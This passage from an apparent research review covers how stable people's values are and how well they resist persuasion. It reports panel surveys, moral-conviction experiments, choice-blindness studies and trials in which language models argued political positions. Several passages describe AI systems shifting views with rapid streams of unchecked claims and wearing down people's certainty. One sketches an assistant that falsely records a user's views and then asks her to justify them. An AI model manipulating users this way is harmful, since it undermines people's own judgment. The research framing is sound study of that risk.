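Suppose a city surveys its residents three times about how they rank freedom and security. The correlations are .70 between the first and second surveys, .70 between the second and third, and .65 between the first and third. Reliability is .70 × .70 / .65, or about .75. True stability from the first survey to the third is .65 / .75, or about .86, so most of the apparent change was noise. If the correlation between the first and third surveys had been .49, reliability would have been 1 and all the change would have been real.

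The calculation depends on three assumptions. Reliability must be the same in every survey. Errors must be independent, which fails if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it. And once people's real positions at the second survey are known, the first survey must not help predict their real positions at the third (the Markov assumption). Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results cast some doubt on equal reliability, because the average correlation rose from .66 between their first two rounds to .74 between the last two, perhaps because people had practised. A 1970 variant by Wiley and Wiley assumes that the amount of error, rather than reliability, stays the same. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* applies both methods, in one case to just 74 adults.

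Small samples are a serious problem for these estimates. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, and that even minor violations of the Markov assumption can bias them badly. With 300 residents, the standard error on a correlation of .65 is about .03. If the city had found .62 or .68 instead, with the other two correlations unchanged, the estimate of true stability would have been .78 or .94.

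The method also counts every passing change as noise. If Ana really does care more about security for a few days after a robbery and then returns to her usual view, the formula treats her answer that week as an error. That may be appropriate when setting a policy that will last ten years, but it may not be for an assistant advising her that week.

### Do people return to their old answers?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, asked whether changes in people's survey answers last. They compared two models of how people answer a repeated question. In the *active updating* model, people adjust their last answer in response to whatever has influenced them since, so a change persists until something else alters it. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed baseline. Events may temporarily move an answer away from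 that baseline, but the next answer tends to return to it.

The models make different predictions about a third survey. If people have fixed baselines, their first and second answers are equally good clues to the third. If they update, the second answer is the better clue. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted this equation, where *y* is a person's answer in each survey:

expected *y*₃ = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁

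Here *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and *φ* is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. A *φ* of .5 fits settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate updating. They applied the model to 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years, in panels between 2006 and 2014. They found no sign of updating in about 40% of items, and most of the others had a *φ* only slightly above .5.

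One item asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had fixed baselines, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had made a lasting change, and they give a similar figure for most items.

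That count is probably too low. If *x* people really changed and half of the rest repeated the new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, so *x* = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. The count also leaves out people who first changed after the second interview. Even doubled to 3.2%, the figure is well below the 11% who gave a different answer two years later.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same items with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They treated each item in each panel as a separate case, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Under the settled-disposition model, people can still give erratic answers as long as they drift back towards their baseline. The model is consistent with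 Converse's older finding that answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart.

The exceptions mostly involved public events or habits that other people help to maintain. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch had a *φ* of .95 in the panel during which the president changed, although the executive branch that people were judging had also changed. Churchgoing and visits to bars also showed more updating than most private opinions. Age made a consistent difference for only 22 items, and for most of those, people aged 30 or under updated more.

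Other researchers dispute how widely this pattern holds. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites long-running panels that found lasting changes after major life transitions, which a four-year panel can easily miss. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that the dispute arises from asking whether people change instead of how much. It reports that change within individuals is common but generally small across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries.

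### Value priorities over years

Schwartz's values seem at first less stable than many attitudes. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) summarises earlier studies in which people's value scores correlated at about .75 over six weeks and .56 over one to two years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys over 12 years. Averaged across nine values, the correlation between neighbouring surveys was about .53 and differed little between one-year and three-year gaps. Over the full 12 years it was .44.

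If real change caused most of the shortfall at one year, the correlation should have fallen much further by year 12. Extending Heise's reasoning to seven surveys gives a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall is real change and how much is measurement error. Under the same assumptions, multiplying the six correlations between neighbouring surveys and dividing by the 12-year correlation gives the fifth power of reliability. This puts reliability at about .55 and true stability over 12 years at about .80. These figures are approximate because they use averages across values, but low reliability is plausible. The Dutch panel used an older list of items that researchers later matched to Schwartz's values, and in Smallenbroek and Stanciu's version, hedonism has only one item.

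People's broad values may therefore change slowly, even though a single survey answer measures them poorly. Young adults are the main exception. Over the 12 years, the average correlation was .34 for Millennials and .47 for Baby-boomers. Self-direction, the value closest to Ana's concern for personal freedom, was the most stable value in the whole sample, but among Millennials its correlation was only .27, lower than the .37 for security.

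A whole generation's values can also shift in the same direction, which correlations would not show. Leijen and colleagues estimated these trends separately and found, for example, that the relative importance of stimulation fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 12 years among Millennial women without higher education. Their sample included only people who answered every survey, and such people may be unusual. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu used 10,860 people from the same panel, including many who dropped out or joined late, and also found more change at younger ages.

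People's most important values seem to last best. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and had them repeatedly pick the most and least important value from short lists. The correlation between the two surveys averaged .55 across 20 values. The researchers also used quantile correlations to estimate how closely the surveys agreed at different levels of importance. For power over resources, the correlation was .25 at the 20th percentile of importance and .92 at the 80th. Most of the other values followed the same pattern.

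Luttrell and Togans, by contrast, found that importance did not help to identify stable attitudes. But for a value, importance is the score itself, so Lake and colleagues' result means that high scores change less than low ones. Lake and colleagues think it unlikely that people simply know their top values and rank the rest haphazardly, because stability declined gradually down the scale instead of dropping below the top few.

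The exceptions matter for anyone looking for shared values to build into an AI system, because benevolence and security were the most important values in the sample overall. Caring for people close to oneself had a correlation of .50 at both the 20th and 80th percentiles, and the security of society had .45 and .50. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push everyone to act on these values, however important each person considers them. Nearly everyone may endorse such a value, but one person's especially high score doesn't indicate that the score will last.

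### Stability without a challenge

The researchers in these studies didn't argue against people's answers, so the results show how stable the answers were, not how well they would resist persuasion. Luttrell and Togans suggest that people with moral attitudes may keep them partly by spending time with people who agree and avoiding opposing information. If so, a chatbot that brings up the other side would remove some of that protection. They also cite a 2019 conference poster in which Brannon and Gawronski found no link between moral conviction and resistance to persuasion across several topics.

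Vaisey and Kiley caution that settled attitudes could still change if people's circumstances did. Their interviews ended in 2014, before people could talk with AI systems that argue fluently about any subject for hours, so the low rate of lasting change they found reflects the influences Americans encountered in those years.

Inconsistent answers do not prove that someone is easy to persuade. A person may keep changing their mind about which of two seemingly equally deserving patients should get a kidney, and still reject any argument for ignoring how many years of life each would gain. To measure resistance to persuasion, researchers have to present counterarguments and compare the people who receive them with similar people who don't.

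## Experiments that challenged people's values before conversational AI

Psychologists have tested people's resistance by placing them in groups that disagreed with them, giving them one-sided essays, and even falsifying their earlier answers. Most of these challenges took a few minutes, so they provide little evidence of how well people would resist weeks of persuasion.

### Standing against a group

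For *On being loud and proud* (2003), Hornsey, Majkut and colleagues recruited 205 Australian students who favoured legal recognition of gay couples. The students rated how far their view was a moral stance, then read invented survey results showing that 85% of students at their university either agreed or disagreed with them. Students whose view had a weak moral basis were less willing to act on it in private, for example by voting for it in a referendum, when they thought most of their peers disagreed. The invented majority made no significant difference to students whose view had a strong moral basis. A second experiment, with 110 students who wanted the government to apologise to Aboriginal Australians, found the same pattern.

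Students whose opinions had a strong moral basis seemed more willing to speak up in public when they thought they were outnumbered, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance in both experiments (*p* = .085 and .082). In a 2007 follow-up, Hornsey and other colleagues found the same effect in such students' intentions, but it disappeared when the researchers offered them a real chance to publish their opinion under their own names. The 2003 experiments measured only willingness to act, so they don't show whether anyone's attitude changed.

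The torture experiment described earlier did measure attitudes, and it put people under more immediate pressure. *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) analyzed the answers of 163 students who had all opposed torture beforehand. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), their average answer moved from −2.28 before the online discussion to −0.20 when they answered in front of the group. Eighty per cent softened their opposition, 17% gave the same answer and 2% became more opposed. When they answered again in private, believing they had disconnected from the group, the average was still −0.23.

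Moral conviction gave only modest protection. Each extra point on the five-point conviction scale was associated with 0.32 points less movement, after adjusting for certainty, importance and religious conviction. The average student scored 3.71 for moral conviction and moved about 2.1 points, so a student with the maximum score of 5 should still have moved about 1.7 points. In some groups, one of the other "students" slightly opposed torture. Having this ally reduced movement by 0.86 points, about twice the reduction associated with going from average to maximum conviction. More certain students also moved less in their private answers, at least before the researchers adjusted for moral conviction. Importance had no clear effect.

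The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's opinion. Because the researchers had selected only people who opposed torture, random error alone would have made some second answers less extreme, so group pressure probably caused somewhat less than the full two-point drop. The students also gave their private answers within minutes, while they still expected to meet the group for a discussion.

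### Telling people that their view is a moral one

People with strong moral convictions may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. Luttrell (2016), in *Making It Moral*, describes experiments that avoided this problem by randomly choosing which people to lead to see their attitude as moral. In one, 73 students wrote their thoughts about recycling. Some then read, in a sham computer analysis, that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs, while the rest read that theirs reflected practical concerns. Everyone then read an essay against recycling, and the students with the "moral" result changed their attitudes less.

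The essay might have been more persuasive to the "practical" group just because it raised practical objections. Luttrell and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people online, using an essay that also raised moral objections. The moral label still made people's attitudes more resistant to change.

In Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016), Richard Petty, who worked on the experiments, says that "you can attach the label to nearly any belief" and immediately strengthen it. Both persuasion experiments concerned recycling, which nearly all participants already favoured, so they can't support such a broad claim. But if the effect extends to newly formed opinions, a persuader could win someone over and then protect the new opinion by telling them it reflects their deepest principles.

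People can also overestimate how well they have resisted a message. The third experiment of *Values and attitude certainty* gave 150 students the same editorial against civil rights policies as the first, followed by the same kind of invented scores. Students given high scores rated their resistance to the editorial at 6.02 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.09 for students given low scores. They were also more willing to act on their attitude. Yet the two groups' attitudes hardly differed, at 6.00 and 5.82. The scores arrived after everyone had read the editorial, so they could not have helped anyone resist it.

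This kind of feedback seems to work best when it fits the person. In another of the paper's experiments, a computer told 97 students that their thoughts rested either on universalism values, such as equality, or on achievement values, such as ambition. Among students who ranked universalism well above achievement, those given the universalism feedback reported more clarity than those given the achievement feedback (7.3 against 5.85). Students who cared relatively less about universalism showed no significant difference. A persuader who understood Ana's values well would therefore know which flattering explanation of her opinion to offer.

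### Moral arguments against moral attitudes

Moral attitudes are easier to change with moral arguments than with practical ones. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty, 2019) compared the two kinds of argument in two studies. In one, which Luttrell describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, several hundred supporters of legal marijuana read one of two essays against legalization. Some read the practical argument that legalization would be expensive and hard to regulate, and others read the moral argument that it would unfairly harm marginalized groups and create exploitative industries.

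Among people who read the practical essay, those who saw the issue in moral terms were harder to persuade. This difference disappeared among people who read the moral essay. People with moral reasons for supporting legalization found the moral essay more persuasive than the practical one, while for people without such reasons it worked no better and sometimes worse. Luttrell suggests that people with moral reasons want to do what is right, so they are open to hearing that they have misjudged what that is.

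This is hard to reconcile with the earlier recycling experiment, in which the moral label made people more resistant even to an essay with moral objections. The results may differ because the sham analysis told people their view was moral without giving a particular moral reason, so the essay had nothing specific to rebut. The earlier essay also mixed moral and practical points, and 100 people is a small sample for comparing two groups.

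Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested moral and practical arguments against a technology much like Ana's station cameras. In their first study, 2,151 Americans gave their views on crime-surveillance technology. A week later, some read a neutral description of it, and others read the same description followed by arguments against it based on harm and misuse, lost freedom, or cost and inefficiency. All three kinds of argument lowered support by almost the same amount, between 0.42 and 0.44 standard deviations. Two more studies, of 1,590 and 1,015 people, found that moral and practical arguments also reduced support for hiring algorithms.

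The two kinds of argument had different side effects. Across the three studies, moral arguments increased moral conviction by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations. Cost arguments reduced it by 0.10 to 0.20, though the smallest drop was not statistically significant. In the third study, moral arguments also increased certainty, importance, centrality and extremity by 0.32 to 0.55 standard deviations. People who had read the moral arguments were slightly less willing to compromise in a bargaining game played for money. Cost arguments increased certainty and extremity but had no significant effect on importance or centrality.

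A person can therefore score as having a strong attitude on most of the usual measures a few minutes after a short text has changed their mind. The drop in moral conviction suggests a further risk that a persuader might first talk about money to make the issue seem less moral, and then find the attitude easier to change. These studies did not test this, because each person received only one message.

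People can also come to see an attitude more as a matter of morality without hearing any argument about the issue. *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* (D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg, 2021) reports three experiments with 823 people in the Netherlands about the blackface character in a Dutch children's festival. In the first, supporters of the tradition read an invented news story in which activists who wanted to change it planned either a respectful public debate or intimidation and, if necessary, violence. Across the experiments, hostile plans led supporters to see their own attitude more as a matter of morality, apparently because the plans made them angry, contemptuous or disgusted. Someone's moral conviction score may therefore partly reflect recent news about their opponents' bad behavior.

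### Does it help if an attitude is central?

Converse's data showed that beliefs central to a person's outlook tend to last, so they might also be expected to resist argument. Brandt and Vallabha (2023) tested this in *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*. They used *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a position from moral values the listener already holds. For example, earlier researchers defended same-sex marriage to American conservatives by describing gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans.

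Brandt and Vallabha treated political attitudes as a network and used the links between them to estimate how central each one was. They then tried to change people's attitudes in three experiments, one with 890 conservatives and two with liberals (1,305 and 1,293 people). Nine of their 12 attempts worked, and central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones. This held for every topic and every measure of centrality they used.

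However, moral reframing may be an especially good way around this defence. A central attitude should be hard to change when giving it up would contradict many other beliefs. A reframed argument avoids much of that conflict because it starts from what the listener already believes. Central attitudes might still resist arguments that directly attack the listener's values.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has found that persuasion works similarly across political groups. In 2018, he, Emily Ekins and David Kirby published experiments that tested five newspaper opinion pieces on members of the public and a sample of elites. The pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects lasted at least a month. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved in the direction of the argument by similar amounts. In 2020, Coppock and other colleagues reported 59 experiments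 on political advertisements with about 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed ratings of a candidate by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect again varied little between groups.

Given these results, a city probably couldn't identify its most persuadable residents from their party alone. Attitude strength could still matter, because every party contains people who are certain of their views and people who aren't. If certainty protected people in each party equally, the party averages would still look alike.

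### Values that people have never had to defend

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied what he called *cultural truisms*, beliefs that almost everyone accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. These beliefs were surprisingly easy to attack, which McGuire attributed to nobody ever having needed to defend them. He found that people held on to a belief better under a strong attack if they had first seen a weaker version of the attack refuted. This procedure is known as *inoculation*, because McGuire borrowed the idea from vaccination.

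In a 1998 paper, Maio and Olson tested whether values are like truisms, in that people rate values such as equality or helpfulness as very important but have few arguments ready for them. They had people analyze their reasons for holding certain values. This changed people's ratings, which suggests the ratings had not rested on well-developed reasons. It had no such effect on people who had first received arguments supporting the values.

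People rarely meet a serious argument against a value such as equality in everyday life, which may help explain why their most important values usually changed least in Lake and colleagues' surveys. In 2003, Mark Bernard, Maio and Olson had people read a message attacking equality. Those who had first worked through arguments about the value lost less of their support for it than those who had not prepared. This suggests that values are vulnerable partly because people haven't rehearsed arguments about them, which they can fix. But the experiment concerned equality, and arguments against equality may be easier or harder to answer than arguments against security or tradition.

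Ana could rate personal freedom 7 out of 7 and belong in either group. If she has spent years debating civil liberties, she has probably heard most of what a chatbot would say. If she has always taken freedom for granted, the city can learn very little from her rating about how highly she would value freedom after an argument. The city could ask for her reasons, but Maio and Olson's results suggest that asking might change her rating.

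### Defending an answer one never gave

A persuader can also misinform people about their own beliefs. In an experiment published in 2012, the Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a paper survey of moral opinions. One statement said that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. The researchers used a magician's trick to replace some statements with their opposites, but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

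Participants did not notice most of the reversals, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. On at least one altered statement, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of the view they had marked minutes earlier.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues then used the method during a Swedish general election campaign. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each person's overall score placed them in the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false overall score as their own. The candidates were arguing about these issues at the time, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain the result.

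In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether false feedback has a lasting effect on political attitudes, in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the false answers attributed to them. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, which suggests that they had not all just noticed the change and played along to avoid embarrassment. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it. Participants seem to have persuaded themselves by explaining a view they had never expressed.

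The usual signs of a strong attitude did little to predict whether people would correct false answers. In the second of these experiments, people more involved in politics were no better at correcting them, although people with better analytical skills were. A 2019 study by Strandberg and colleagues measured the strength of each attitude. Its 118 participants corrected 58% of the altered answers. They were more likely to correct an answer when their attitude was more extreme, but neither centrality nor commitment (the measure closest to certainty) predicted a correction.

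Choice blindness differs from losing an argument because the participants heard no case for the other side until they made one themselves. An assistant could easily produce the same conditions. It might keep a summary of Ana's views that wrongly records her as supporting the cameras. If it then asked her to confirm the summary and explain why she supports them, her explanation would look like fresh evidence that the summary was right.

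### Which kinds of strength protect against which challenges

| Challenge | What reduced change | What gave no clear protection |
|---|---|---|
| A majority that disagrees | One ally; to a smaller degree, moral conviction | Importance |
| Practical arguments | Seeing the attitude as moral | Not established |
| Moral arguments | A moral label, in one small experiment | Having moral reasons for the attitude |
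| Arguments built on the listener's own values | Not established | Centrality |
| A first attack on a widely shared value | Rehearsing arguments beforehand | A high importance rating |
| A false record of one's own answer | Extremity and analytical skill | Centrality, commitment and political involvement |

The entries differ in quality. Brandt and Vallabha's experiments included nearly 3,500 people, while the evidence that a moral label protects attitudes comes from two experiments with 173 people in total. Luttrell and Togans cite other work in which persuasive arguments changed moralized attitudes less, but they also cite the conference poster that found no such link. The findings may be mixed because the result depends on whether the arguments are moral or practical.

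These experiments barely examined certainty, although it predicted stability better than importance did when nobody challenged people's answers. People who were more certain changed their private answers about torture somewhat less, but the department-store experiment described earlier suggests that certainty can have the opposite effect when people have mixed feelings.

A persuader who can try several approaches needs only one to work. If Ana isn't moved by hearing that cameras cost less than extra staff, she may still be open to the argument that people afraid to travel at night have lost some freedom too.

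## Experiments in which AI argues about politics and facts

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, unlike a printed essay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much talking with AI changes people's political views, in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted people's views 41% and 52% more, respectively, in conversation than with a 200-word message.

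### What makes a model persuasive

The researchers gave each model one of several instructions about how to argue. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Models told to use moral reframing, the method Brandt and Vallabha tested, persuaded people less than models with the basic instruction.

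That is surprising because moral arguments worked well on people with moral attitudes in the essay experiments. But this comparison averages over everyone, including people who saw nothing moral in the issue they discussed, so moral reframing may still work on those who do. Moral reframing may also have left less room for facts, which would matter because instructions that led models to make more checkable claims tended to make them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

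The researchers tried giving models a person's initial rating and reasons, and training models on details such as age and party, but this personal information made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Training aimed directly at persuasion helped some models more. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, a small, freely available model improved from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o.

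Skilled human persuaders do worse than the leading models, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 18,978 conversations in which some participants talked with an AI and others with a person, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants' views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In the first two studies, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

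The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, someone who could defend a view well against a human opponent may not get the chance to defend it against a chatbot.

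### Candidates and conspiracy theories

AI can also change which candidate people prefer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one candidate or one that argued for the rival. On a 0–100 scale of preference between the two candidates, the groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the 2024 American presidential election, 10.0 points apart in the 2025 Canadian election and 9.9 points apart in the 2025 Polish presidential election. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so a single chatbot moved the average Canadian or Polish voter by about five points. Telling the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence reduced the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

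Factual beliefs can also change substantially. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it in a discussion with them. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

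### How much of the change lasts

Most shifts in policy attitudes fade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months later, with a median of ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

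These figures suggest that the fading slows down. If an effect that fell to 40% of its original size in one month kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the later experiment found about 14%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and issues. This slowing fits the idea, from the repeated surveys, that people mostly return to a baseline, although a small part of the change may be a change in the baseline itself.

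If a city surveyed Ana a week after her conversations, much of the chatbot's influence would therefore probably still be present. After several months, most of it would be gone, provided she had stopped discussing cameras with the chatbot. People who use an assistant every day don't get such a break, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

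### Do firmly held attitudes resist?

These averages could hide a group of people whom the AI barely moved. The political scientist Yamil Velez argues in *The Fairest Test* that giving everyone the same issue mixes people who care deeply about it with people who don't care at all. To find out whether strong attitudes are harder to change, researchers need to measure attitude strength before the conversation.

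The election experiments weakly suggest that AI persuades people less when their preferences are more settled. AI moved people least in the American contest, where preferences were also the most settled. In the United States, a statistical model that relied mainly on people's earlier answers accounted for 94% of the variation in their later ones, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. But the experiments differed in other ways, including their timing and the AI models they used, so attitude strength may not explain the difference in persuasion.

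Lin and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot's effect depended on a voter's initial preference. In the United States, the gap between the two chatbots' effects was slightly larger among voters who leaned towards Donald Trump, and in Canada and Poland there was no clear difference. These tests provide little evidence about whether the strength of a voter's preference mattered, because the researchers looked for a steady rise or fall along a scale from strong support for one candidate to strong support for the other. If committed voters at both ends resisted equally and people in the middle were persuaded, a straight line fitted to the results could still be flat.

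A smaller experiment in the same research is a better test. In it, 501 people rated their support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted anyone below 20 as a strong opponent and anyone above 80 as a strong supporter. Half of each group talked with an AI that argued against their position, and the other half had a control conversation. People in between talked with an AI that argued either for or against the measure.

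The table gives the difference between the two halves of each group after the conversation, in points. Positive numbers mean more support for legalisation.

| Attitude | Strong opponents: AI for legalisation vs control | Middle group: AI for vs AI against | Strong supporters: AI against legalisation vs control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot measure | 14.8 | 22.7 | −5.6 |
| Legalising psychedelics | 17.2 | 16.1 | −5.1 |
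| Legalising drugs in general | 7.6 (n.s.) | 8.9 | −4.1 (n.s.) |
| Legalising cannabis | −1.3 (n.s.) | 2.6 (n.s.) | 1.7 (n.s.) |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | 3.1 (n.s.) | 5.3 | −3.0 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests)

These results don't clearly show that extreme attitudes in general are harder to change. The middle group's 22.7 points combine the effects of pushes in both directions, so each AI moved people by about 11 points if the two were equally effective. Strong supporters moved about half that far, but strong opponents moved at least that far. The estimate for strong opponents is imprecise because there were only 99 of them, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

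The strong opponents may have held extreme views without having thought much about the subject. Someone who has always assumed that drugs should be illegal can tick 5 out of 100 without ever having heard an argument for the medical use of psychedelics. Their views resemble McGuire's truisms, which people strongly endorsed but were bad at defending. The supporters may have had more practice at defending their view, since it was less conventional, or the AI may have had better arguments for legalisation than against it.

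### Testing the attitudes people care about most

In *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), participants each wrote down a political position they cared about deeply. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, turned each position into a survey item and wrote arguments for and against it. Participants read the arguments instead of talking with the model.

The positions people chose looked strong by every measure. In the second of five experiments, people also picked an issue they followed but had no strong opinion about. On the issue they cared about, 81% gave exactly the same rating a week later, compared with 44% on the other issue. Average certainty on a nine-point scale was 8.4 for the issue they cared about and 5.8 for the other.

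Participants then read four short arguments on each issue. Depending on the group, these all supported their position, all opposed it or were evenly mixed. The researchers told some people to focus on whether the arguments were true and others to relate them to their existing beliefs. Among people told to focus on truth, those who read only opposing arguments ended up 0.17 points less certain about their core issue than those who read only supporting ones. For the issue on which they held a weaker attitude, the difference was 0.52 points. This suggests that a stronger attitude gave some protection against opposing arguments, but the pattern reversed among people told to think about their existing beliefs, with differences of 0.13 points for the core issue and 0.02 for the weaker one. Averaged over both instructions, the differences were 0.15 points for the core issue and 0.27 for the weaker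 one, and chance could explain the gap between them.

The scale may also miss some drops in certainty. Nearly half of these participants chose the highest certainty rating on every item about their core issue. If such a person's certainty was well above the top of the scale, it could have fallen somewhat without changing the score.

A longer argument had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, participants read either a paragraph-long "passionate rebuttal" of their core position or an unrelated text. The rebuttal lowered agreement with their position by half a point on a seven-point scale, about as much as the newspaper opinion pieces described earlier shifted ordinary readers' views. Participants with more political knowledge changed their views more, although the evidence for this difference was borderline (*p* = .048).

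Hackenburg and colleagues found a hint of the opposite in their contest with human experts. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The lead could have been smaller among knowledgeable people because they resisted the AI more or because humans did relatively well with them. Of the 14 participant characteristics tested, only initial attitude also clearly changed the AI's lead. The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the stance, perhaps because they had more room to move. Of those who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

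Researchers have tested importance and moral conviction less directly. Costello and his colleagues found that conspiracy beliefs fell even among people who considered them important to their identity. Importance did not make them immune, but the result doesn't show how much it protected them. In the American and Canadian election experiments, the chatbots changed voters' preferences even though most conversations were about the issue or personal quality that the voter had named as most important in choosing a candidate.

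Lin and colleagues also used an algorithm to search a list of characteristics for those that distinguished the voters whose preferences moved most. The list included how important people thought it was to consider a candidate's policies. Trust in AI mattered most in Canada, where people with more trust moved further, and age mattered most in Poland, where older people moved less. The search was exploratory and did not include moral conviction, so the essay experiments remain the better guide to how moral conviction might work against an AI.

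### When the conversation changes the strength of an attitude

A person's certainty can change with or without a change in their opinion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people had personalised conversations with GPT-4, many of them about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The researchers told the model to strengthen a person's stated view, weaken it or talk about something other than politics. The political conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that the AI could increase confidence.

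This is a problem for any plan that treats certainty as a sign that an attitude is safe. Certainty predicted stability in most of Luttrell and Togans's surveys, but nobody was trying to lower it. A persuader could use one conversation to make Ana doubt her view of the cameras and a later one to offer her a different view. To test this, researchers would have to try to persuade people again after the first conversation and compare those who had lost confidence with those who hadn't.

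Losing confidence can also be an improvement, because some people are more certain than their evidence justifies. If Ana learns that the research on cameras is mixed, she should become less certain. But her new score would be the same if the chatbot had worn her down with invented statistics.

The absence of any strengthening may partly reflect how certain people already were. In Velez and Liu's first experiment, 71% of participants rated their certainty about their core position at the maximum before reading anything, so their ratings could not increase. People may be less certain at first about issues someone else has chosen, but their confidence about prominent political questions could still be high enough to make decreases easier to detect than increases.

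Velez and Liu designed new questions to get around this limit, asking how willing people were to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it. In the fourth experiment, GPT-3 wrote rebuttals that harshly attacked the participant, and people who read them became more willing to do both. The fifth experiment compared hostile rebuttals with civil ones. The hostile rebuttals again made people more willing to make sacrifices, but not more willing to defend their position in public. The civil rebuttals made them less willing to defend it.

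The tone of an argument can therefore determine whether a firm attitude hardens or softens. A polite assistant is a greater risk to such attitudes than an abusive one, because hostility gives people a reason to resist. Surviving a hostile debate does not show that a value would also survive a debate with a patient and friendly opponent.

### Evidence from four weeks of conversation

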